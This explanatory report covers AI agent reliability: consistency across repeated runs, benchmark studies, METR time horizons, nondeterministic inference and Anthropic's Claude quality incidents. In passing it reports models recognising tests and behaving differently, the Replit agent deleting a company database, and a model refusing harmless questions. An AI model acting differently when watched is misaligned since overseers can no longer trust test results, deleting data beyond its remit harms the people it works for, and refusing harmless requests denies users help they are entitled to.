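The erratic agent is better when someone can tell a good result from a bad one before it takes effect. A programmer with good tests who runs it five times will almost always get a version that works, whereas rerunning the steady agent adds nothing. Repeated runs can help even without tests if the decision is yes or no. If the erratic agent considers each refund five times and the shop follows the majority, the decision will be right 94% of the time. But voting lowers accuracy on claims that the agent usually gets wrong. If it is right 40% of the time, the majority will be right only 32% of the time.

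Rabanser and colleagues consider a broader version of this objection, that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming tool is of little use if it produces the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may get past an obstacle that would stop a more consistent one. They answer that users can leave out any measure that conflicts with their purpose. This seems right for ideas and routes, but a shop still needs consistent decisions. It has to take any vote among repeated runs before it pays a refund, because it can't pay several times and keep the best result.

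### The Princeton study of 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University presented their study at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026, so the study does not cover the strongest current models.

The researchers used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, read files or run code. The other was the airline part of τ-bench, which they cut from 50 tasks to 26 because another team had found errors in the rest. The errors had distorted other measurements as well as the success rates. For example, an agent that solved a task and was confident of its answer looked overconfident if the answer key was wrong.

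Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to zero where the model allowed it. Even at zero, small numerical differences on the servers can change the output. They also ran the tasks with altered data formats and with five rewordings of each request, which imitated hurried typing with abbreviations, typos and missing capitals. In another set of runs, they injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls with probability 0.2. After each task, they asked the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

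The study turns these runs into scores from 0 to 1 on four dimensions.

**Consistency** is the average of three scores. The first, for outcomes, is the (2p − 1)² measure described earlier, which gives the steady agent 1 and the erratic agent 0.36. Five runs tend to overstate this score, because a short series often looks more uniform than the true success rate implies. With the observed rate in place of p, the erratic agent would score about 0.49 on average. The second score compares which actions the agent took in each run and in what order. The third measures variation in resources such as time and cost. It equals exp(−v), where v is the standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over the resources. If v is 0.5, the score is 0.61.

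**Robustness** compares the success rate under changed conditions with the normal rate, separately for faults, formats and rewordings, and averages the three ratios.

**Predictability** concerns whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its results. With confidence c between 0 and 1, and y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is:

1 − average of (c − y)²

To score well, an agent needs good *calibration*, meaning it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. It also needs good *discrimination*, meaning it states higher confidence when it has succeeded than when it has failed. If the erratic agent always states 80%, its calibration is perfect and it scores 0.84, but the shop can't tell from this which refunds to check. A steady agent that states 100% for the tasks it can do and 0% for the others scores 1.

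**Safety** is calculated by multiplying the share of tasks with a rule violation by the average severity of those violations, then subtracting the result from 1. GPT-4o acted as judge, and each violation had a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. An agent that broke a rule in 4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, would score 0.98. The overall score leaves out safety and averages the other three dimensions.

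### What improved and what did not

Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Newer models also broke fewer rules, and the most capable model from each company did best. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

Consistency of outcomes barely improved. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in every run, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more between runs. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. On GAIA, their use of computing resources also varied widely, and for most models it was less predictable on harder questions.

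Some of this stagnation may come from the formula. If an agent's chance of success on every task rises from 20% to 50%, its outcome consistency falls from 0.36 to 0, even though its pass^5 rises from 0.03% to 3%. A flat consistency score can therefore mean that agents now sometimes succeed on tasks they used to fail every time. A low score is more worrying for an agent that already succeeds on most of its tasks.

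Most models coped well with altered formats and injected faults. But the fault test was milder than its 0.2 probability of a call failing suggests, because the published procedure retries a failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls fail permanently, so an agent that makes 20 calls would have at least one permanent failure in about a third of its runs.

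Rewording caused more trouble, mainly on GAIA, where several models lost substantial accuracy. Most of the leading models handled reworded airline requests well. The researchers attribute this to the airline agent having only a few valid actions, which limits the damage from a misreading. On the open web, a slightly different reading can lead an agent to run an entirely different search.

Discrimination, or how well an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures, improved on the airline tasks but stagnated or got worse on GAIA. Even on the airline tasks, it was too weak to be much help in deciding which cases to leave to the agent and which to pass to staff. For most models, choosing cases by stated confidence worked no better than choosing them at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

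Overall scores rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, while success rates rose steadily on both. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability has lagged behind capability. This conclusion depends on their broad use of "reliability", since they designed the overall score to be independent of the success rate. By the narrower definition used here, an agent that completes more airline tasks is more reliable for customers who each make one such request. Pan and colleagues would probably disagree, because they treat average benchmark accuracy as a measure of capability only. On either view, the newer agents succeed more often but are not much better at getting the same result twice.

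Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover little of what agents do, and that they tested each with only one *scaffold*, the software that connects a model to its tools. Another scaffold might give quite different results. Their safety scores rely on a language model's judgement, and other researchers could reasonably choose different measures. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more consistent than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy. With only 26 airline tasks, one task can change a success rate by almost four percentage points.

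The researchers also argue that their measures could have given early warning of real incidents, such as the Replit agent's deletion of a company database. This is only plausible, because they matched each incident to a measure afterwards and did not test the agents involved.

### Whether better models make these measures redundant

Rabanser and colleagues argue that consistency is still worth measuring separately, even as models improve, because current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They also expect researchers to keep writing harder benchmarks. They accept that separate measures would be unnecessary for an agent that never fails, since it would automatically be consistent.

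The more times an agent has to succeed, the closer to perfect it must be. If its average success rate is a, its pass^k (the chance that it succeeds in all k attempts at a task) is at least a^k. An average of 97.9% guarantees a pass^5 of 90%, but guaranteeing 90% for 1,000 attempts requires an average of 99.99%.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on much stronger models. The team, at Google, wrote 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, which differ in details such as names, order or layout. The team asked each of 18 models every question six times. The models answered directly, without tools, so the results concern single answers, not the longer work of agents.

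The strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, 16 correct answers in all. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on one attempt but averaged 86% on this measure.

| Model | One attempt | Same question, four times | Four variants, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 95.8% | 86.9% |
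| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

For the best models, repeating the same question made little difference to the score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% to about 91.5% over four attempts, but it fell only to 97.5%. Astra is therefore close to the steady agent, because nearly all its errors are on questions that it gets wrong every time. Most of the drop to 92.4% came from adding the variants, since each new variant could be another question that Astra always gets wrong.

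These errors are steady but hard to predict. Among the 12 best models, in most families with any wrong answer, the model erred on only one variant and answered the other three correctly every time. This weakens the case for the steady agent, which depends on staff being able to learn what kinds of task to keep away from it. A shop's agent might handle nearly every gift-card order correctly but fail repeatedly on one that looks just like the others.

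Different models also tended to get the same variants wrong. In one family of questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models had trouble with the same variant, so a second model would have been a poor backup for that question. Of the 108 answers to that variant, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 of 324 for the other three variants combined.

About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as by miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. Giving a model more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. When Kelly and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score rose from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks.

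These results partly support the capability objection. The models that scored best on one attempt were generally also the most consistent, and the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time shrank from 80 percentage points for the weakest model to 8 for the strongest. But repetition still turned small differences in ability into large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29.4 points behind on the strict measure. About 4 of those points came from refusals to answer harmless questions.

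Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the scores are not error rates for everyday use. However, 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting the questions. People working without calculators or other aids answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested them on the variants or on repeated attempts, so the study does not show that people are more consistent than the models.

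On realistic work, the best models still fall well short of the success rate that would guarantee consistent results. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do as part of their normal work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### Task lengths at 50% and 80% success

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can do. It pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The horizon describes how difficult a task is for a person, so the agent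 may finish much faster.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. If the same curve held up to 99%, the horizon would be about half a minute.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The shape of the curve is also in doubt. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. GPT-5's 80% horizon lies in this range, where a small change in the success rate can move the horizon a long way. The half-minute figure therefore only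 roughly illustrates how demanding a 99% success rate is.

Horizons have grown quickly since then, and so has the uncertainty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the interval is wide because the suite has few very long tasks and strong models now complete nearly all the others. In May 2026 METR warned that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

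METR says that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If that continues, the tasks agents can complete 80% of the time will keep getting longer, but they will remain several times shorter than the tasks agents complete half the time. A company that looks only at the 50% figure could easily give an agent work that is far too long for it to complete reliably.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They come with full instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model recognises tests. Even a long record of success in tests is therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use.

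## Why one prompt run a thousand times gives different answers

Some of the variation between repeated runs is deliberate, because language models normally generate text partly at random. Users can often switch this randomness off, but the answers may still vary. The remaining variation comes mostly from how servers do arithmetic for many customers at once, and engineers now know how to remove it.

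### How a model chooses each token

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are whole words or pieces of words. At each step, it uses the prompt and everything it has written so far to score every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick one token at random, which is called *sampling*. It then adds the token to the text, and the next step begins.

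The temperature setting controls how much the scores matter. If token i has score s_i and the temperature is T, its probability is proportional to exp(s_i / T). If two tokens have probabilities of 60% and 40% at a temperature of 1, they have probabilities of 69% and 31% at 0.5. As the temperature approaches zero, the more likely token's probability approaches 100%. At zero, the software takes the token with the highest score. This *greedy decoding* involves no random choice, so the same prompt should always produce the same text.

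### A thousand runs at temperature zero

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tested whether a model gives the same answer to the same prompt at temperature zero. They gave Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and had it write 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

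All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 runs gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are true, but the model calculates each token from the text before it, so a harmless difference can lead to a very different answer later.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with a smaller model. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a busy server. The outputs usually matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, but rarely agreed for more than a few tokens after it.

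The outputs start to differ where two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li et al., 2025) reports an example in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run of the same prompt, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Numerical differences had moved each probability by about three percentage points, which was enough to change the word.

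### How server load changes the arithmetic

Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* form, as a fixed number of significant digits and a scale. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the remaining digits don't fit. Every addition can involve such rounding, so the order of the additions affects the total. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding in the first step, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

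Language models commonly use a much coarser format called BF16, which holds only two or three decimal digits. In BF16, 1.00012 becomes 1.

A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models. To keep the chip busy, a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*. Kernels divide the work differently depending on the size of the batch. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a kernel that adds rows of four numbers. With four rows in the batch, each processor core can take whole rows and add from left to right, as ((a + b) + c) + d. With only one row, some cores would be idle, so two cores split the row and calculate (a + b) + (c + d).

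Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 1,000, 4, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right gives 1,000, because each 4 is lost to rounding. Adding the first two numbers, then the last two, and then combining the results gives 1,010, because the last two 4s make 8, which is large enough to change the rounded total.

The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the server, which a customer cannot see or control. Their requests change the order of the additions, which slightly changes the scores and occasionally reverses a near-tie between two tokens. The text of their requests does not leak into the answer.

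### Why concurrent threads are an incomplete explanation

According to Thinking Machines Lab, generating text with a language model does not normally involve GPU cores adding their results to a shared total as soon as they finish. Such an operation can make floating-point totals vary from run to run because the cores finish in an unpredictable order, and this is a common explanation for why the same prompt gives different answers.

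Two small experiments support this. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same pair of matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit, even though the calculation used floating-point numbers and many cores. But the result for a single row changed when the lab multiplied it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows instead of on its own. A server whose kernels behave this way would give the same answers if exactly the same requests arrived together again. Switching to another type of chip might not help, because its kernels could also depend on batch size.

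*BlockLock* (Qi, Reviriego and colleagues, 2026) reports an exception in which one default kernel on Nvidia's H100 chip could produce different texts from the same prompt even when the batch held a single request. At the 280th step, one score changed from 24.625 to 24.5, the smallest change BF16 can represent at that size, and two tokens swapped places in the ranking. Disabling the kernel made the runs identical. The paper does not establish what went wrong inside the kernel, so thread timing may have been responsible.

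### Keeping the order of addition fixed

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request gets the same numerical result no matter how many other requests share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the kernels for the three model operations that add up long lists of numbers.

**Normalisation** rescales the numbers that represent each token, using the average of their squares. The batch-invariant version always computes a token's entire sum of squares on one core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle.

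Matrix multiplication makes up much of a model's work. When a batch is small, standard libraries split the sums or switch to different chip instructions, and either can change the order of addition. Using one configuration for every batch size keeps the order the same but reduces the operation's speed by about 20%.

**Attention** combines information from earlier tokens, so its sums grow with the length of the text. Splitting these sums across cores is hard to avoid, because one long conversation would otherwise leave most of the chip idle. Standard software chooses the number of pieces based on how many cores it needs to fill, and might divide 1,000 tokens into four pieces of 250. The new kernel instead fixes the size of each piece, giving three of 256 and one of 232 whatever the load. It also arranges stored and new tokens in the same way, so the result is the same whether the server processes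 a prompt all at once or in parts.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version, and 42 seconds with a later one with an improved attention kernel.

### How much hardware can change a test score

Yuan and colleagues measured how much these numerical differences affect benchmark results. They ran four models at temperature zero on 12 server configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. Two of the models were *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length in writing before they answer and so have more opportunities to diverge.

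The largest effect was on a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 problems, had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 configurations, or just under three problems. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The length of the model's answers to AIME problems typically varied by about 9,000 tokens.

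Using more precise numbers largely removed the problem. Over 90% of the model's answers on the larger set diverged at some point between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, a 32-bit format. FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits but calculates in 32 bits. It used 34% less memory than FP32, and under 3.4% of answers diverged.

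Higher precision makes rounding less likely to reverse a near-tie between tokens, even when the type of GPU changes. Batch invariance guarantees identical results, but only on the same hardware and software. Researchers can also keep the randomness and average many runs. Yuan and colleagues used sampling to measure one model's AIME accuracy across configurations, and found a standard deviation of 1.7 points with 16 runs per problem and 0.4 with 64.

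A model's overall score can stay stable even when its individual responses vary. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school mathematics problems through the model Qwen3-30B under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, but accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. The results were not reproducible bit for bit, but they supported the same conclusion about the model's ability.

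### The falling cost of identical outputs

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. In tests of 50 runs, the normal mode gave as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode always gave one. The deterministic mode also worked above temperature zero, because software can generate its "random" choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and reusing the seed repeats the choices exactly. It took 34% longer on average, and LMSYS recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

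Batch-invariant kernels slow down every request in a batch, even if only one customer needs a repeatable answer. With 11 requests in progress, Gond and colleagues measured 931 tokens a second in SGLang's normal mode, but only 415 when one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at full speed and then rechecks the tokens in groups of a fixed size. Because the size never changes, the check always adds numbers in the same order. If the check gives a different token, the server discards everything from that point and continues from the corrected text. This kept the speed at 911 tokens a second, though the slowdown grows with the share of requests that need checking.

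Zhao and colleagues' CoRun system also keeps the standard kernels. It processes each prompt alone, then pads every batch to a fixed size with dummy entries while the model generates its answers. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant kernels and 32.6 with CoRun. The dummy entries waste a lot of computation when few customers are active, so CoRun suits large jobs better than lightly used servers.

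Xin and colleagues noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant. The order of addition still changes because the serving software chooses the kernel and its settings based on the batch. Their system, Detent, analyses this selection process to find the few values that depend on the batch, and sets them to constants before the server starts.

| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
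| Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025 | Standard vLLM, another serving program | 1.6 to 2.1 times the total time |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, September 2025 | Standard SGLang | 1.34 times the total time, on average |
| LLM-42, January 2026 | Standard SGLang | 2% fewer tokens a second, with one request in 11 deterministic |
| CoRun, August 2026 | vLLM's deterministic mode | 15% to 324% more tokens a second |
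| Detent, November 2026 | Standard vLLM and SGLang | 1.04 to 1.17 times the latency per token |

These figures come from different models, chips and workloads, and use different baselines. CoRun's gain looks large because it is compared with a slow deterministic mode. Its writing step took about 1.7 times as long as with standard software. Xin and colleagues measured the existing deterministic modes at 1.67 to 10.3 times standard latency, but that range includes overloaded servers whose queues kept growing.

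Detent did better than LLM-42 for live traffic in a direct comparison on the same hardware. Even when LLM-42 had to make only 2% of requests deterministic, its median response time was 15% to 20% longer than Detent's with all requests deterministic. But Detent's speed depends on tuning it for the expected traffic. With settings meant for a different workload, one model took up to 4.17 times as long per token.

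### What identical outputs make possible

Exact repetition helps engineers find faults. If the shop's refund agent misreads an email, they can rerun the prompt, get the same mistake, and change one thing at a time until it disappears. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, an elusive fault becomes a solid one. Any unexplained difference also becomes a warning sign, whereas on an ordinary server engineers may dismiss it as noise. Exact repetition is especially useful for faults that depend on the batch, such as the compiler fault at Anthropic that the next section describes.

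Reproducing an agent's run requires a deterministic model, and the order database and every other tool must return what they returned the first time. Engineers may therefore prefer to replay the run from its log.

Evaluations become easier to compare, because server load can no longer affect the score. It can no longer affect an agent's actions either. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests in which a model had to call a software function, and in two of them, changing only the other requests in the batch changed the call. That is about 1%, but a changed call could result in a different refund.

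Deterministic arithmetic can also stabilise *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers. One program usually generates the answers while another updates the model, and small numerical differences between the two can disrupt training. In an experiment by Xin and colleagues, the average reward fell from 0.73 to 0.44 with standard software, but reached 0.84 when both programs produced identical numbers. Thinking Machines Lab found that a statistical correction for the mismatch also prevented such a collapse.

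### Checking which model a provider ran

Customers often pay one company to run a model that another company made. The provider could save money by *quantising* the model (storing its numbers with fewer bits) or substituting a smaller one. If inference is deterministic, a customer with the same model, hardware, software and settings can check for this by repeating a request and seeing whether the answer matches exactly. Few customers can copy a provider's whole setup, so a practical check has to tolerate small numerical differences.

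Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed such a check. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which software adds random noise to each token's score and takes the highest total:

z_i = s_i + T × g_i

Here g_i is noise drawn from a distribution chosen so that each token has the same chance of being picked as in ordinary sampling. If the provider and the customer use the same seed, they get the same noise. The customer feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model and works out which token should have come next at each position. The score for each position is the difference in z between the expected token and the provider's token. It is zero if the tokens match, and small if rounding reversed a near-tie.

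Over 98% of tokens matched in honest runs. A customer averages the scores over many tokens and compares the result with the range that honest setups produce. This comparison separated a model quantised to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Subtler changes, such as storing only the attention data in 8 bits, took thousands of tokens to detect. For Qwen3-30B, the basic version could not reliably detect a change in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 when the honest runs came from different types of GPU.

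In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the method to audit five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. They sent each company 2,000 prompts at temperature zero, which requires no shared seed. Groq and Silicon Flow gave results consistent with the precision they advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged further from the reference. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that a setup differs from the reference but doesn't prove that it is worse.

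A dishonest provider could run the correct model only for requests at temperature zero and a cheaper one for all others. Customers can check those other requests only if the provider lets them set the seed and discloses its sampling method.

The method does not work for customers of closed models, because they have no copy of the weights. They also cannot see the provider's hidden instructions or the seed, as Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*. *From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security for hosted models, notes that statistical tests let these customers compare a service only with its own earlier answers. They may discover that something changed, but they cannot tell which model is running.

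Song proposes cryptographic proofs as an alternative. The provider publishes a sealed commitment to its model and settings, then proves that an answer came from them without revealing either. Checking a proof takes about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, but producing one took 450 seconds on a GPU for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of the size of a leading model. The proof covers only a sample of the calculation, so at the proof's default settings a provider could skip just under half the work without detection. Stricter settings reduce the amount a provider could skip but require more computation.

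### What identical outputs do not guarantee

A deterministic model can be wrong in the same way every time. In Xin and colleagues' test, Qwen3-30B produced exactly the same text under every load when run in SGLang's deterministic mode. Its accuracy was 93.6%, so it got the same 84 problems wrong each time. Fixing the order of addition makes the rounding consistent, but doesn't in itself make the answer more likely to be correct.

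Determinism also changes how to test for reliability. At temperature zero, a model that answers a prompt correctly once will answer it correctly a thousand times on the same setup, so pass^k for that prompt equals the success rate on one attempt. Repeating the prompt provides no new evidence about the failure rate, so testers have to vary the prompts, as a real shop's customers would.

Determinism also doesn't make a model robust to rewording. Even an extra space creates a new input, and batch invariance doesn't guarantee that the new output will match the original. In Kelly and colleagues' study, even the best models made mistakes on near-identical questions.

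The guarantee also holds only while the setup stays the same. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes in hardware, kernel version or number format, and Detent's outputs match only for one model, one deployment and one set of fixed values. A routine software upgrade can therefore change the answers even if the model stays the same.

Customers of a hosted model have little control over any of this. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, warns that a vendor can change the model or withdraw the service. After a withdrawal, researchers can no longer rerun their published experiments on it, and a shop cannot rerun the model on a refund request disputed last year. Saved outputs still show what the model wrote, but nobody outside the vendor can test how it would have answered a slightly different request.

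Downloadable weights offer better protection because users can keep a copy of them and of the software that ran them. Users still need compatible hardware, and the copy does not let them rebuild the model from its training data. Hatta notes that even releasing all the data, code and weights may not be enough to recreate the weights bit for bit, since the result also depends on the hardware and on how work was scheduled during training.

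## Two declines in Claude's quality that Anthropic's tests missed

A hosted service can get worse even when the vendor hasn't changed the model's weights. Users of Anthropic's model Claude complained of worse answers in August 2025 and again in March 2026. Each time, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to tell from ordinary variation in feedback, but eventually traced them to three separate causes. The 2025 causes were in the servers that run the model, and the 2026 causes were in the software around it, mainly Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

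Most of the evidence comes from two Anthropic reports, *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026). Outsiders cannot check most of the figures, because only Anthropic holds the server records.

### Three server faults in 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's system began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for an upcoming version that could handle texts of a million tokens. The fault affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service, the peak was 0.18%.

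About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. A small share of requests can affect many people because each person sends a lot of them. For example, if 0.8% of requests were misrouted at random, someone who sent 45 would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. The actual errors were clustered, because once the wrong server had handled a request, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server. As a result, some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing.

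On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked questions in English got answers with a Thai greeting in the middle, and some programmers got code with obvious syntax errors.

The third fault involved a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions for a chip. In December 2024, Anthropic had noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the choices at temperature zero. The compiler had converted some 16-bit calculations to 32 bits for speed, so two steps that should have agreed on the top token could disagree. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in late August 2025 when they fixed the mismatch, because they believed it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a fault in a fast, approximate method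 for finding the most probable tokens. This method returned completely wrong results with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

Suppose a model gives "Paris" a probability of 95%. If the software drops "Paris", the model has to choose from the words that share the other 5%. The same prompt might work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the fault's behaviour. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. Anthropic never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

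### Three product changes in 2026

Claude Code has an *effort* setting that affects how much *thinking*, or written reasoning, the model does before it acts. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium because long thinking sometimes made the program look frozen. Its tests had shown that medium effort gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a notice inside the program, but it underestimated how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and the company restored the high default on 7 April.

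A caching bug followed on 26 March. Servers keep a temporary copy of a conversation to avoid reprocessing all of it for each message, but the copy expires when the user is away. To make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, Anthropic meant to delete the model's older thinking once, but the program deleted it on every turn for the rest of the session. This left Claude with a record of its actions but not the reasoning behind them, and users noticed repetition and strange choices of tools. Anthropic believes the bug also used up customers' usage limits faster, because each deletion made the stored copy useless.

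On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Weeks of testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed the instructions one line at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the length limit.

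| Cause | Introduced | Fixed or reversed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 to 16 September | 30 to 42 |
| Corrupted output | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August 2025 | 4 to 12 September | 9 to 18 |
| Lower default effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
| Caching bug | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Length limit | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

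The dates for misrouting cover Anthropic's own services and Google's cloud. The repair on Amazon's cloud was still under way when Anthropic published its report.

Anthropic deals with outright errors much faster than declines in quality. *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), a notice on Anthropic's status page, records a rise in failed requests on 27 November. The company announced a fix six minutes after the first notice. Software can count failed requests, but a poor answer reaches the user as a successful response.

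### How many trials it takes to detect a small decline

Anthropic blamed the 2025 delay partly on "noisy" evaluations, whose scores vary by chance. It has not published their size, so the calculations here are only an illustration. Suppose that Claude completes 80% of test tasks and that a change lowers this to 77%. Testers run n independent trials on each version. As in the calculation for driverless cars, they want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*), and they accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, the number of trials per version is:

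n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 replaces the earlier 1.645 because this test checks for changes in either direction. The formula gives about 2,900 trials per version. Detecting a fault that affects few requests takes far more trials, even if the fault ruins all of those requests, because the requests that still work dilute the effect.

| Illustrative decline from 80% | New success rate | Trials per version |
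|---|---|---|
| Drop of 3 points | 77% | 2,900 |
| 0.8% of requests affected, all of them fail | 79.36% | 62,000 |
| 0.8% affected, half of their usual successes lost | 79.68% | 247,000 |
| 16% affected, all of them fail | 67.2% | 180 |

The 247,000 figure is probably closer to what Anthropic faced in early August, because the company found that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An agent that writes one corrupted line of code may see the error when it runs the program and correct it. Its test score then stays the same, although the user has waited longer and paid for more tokens.

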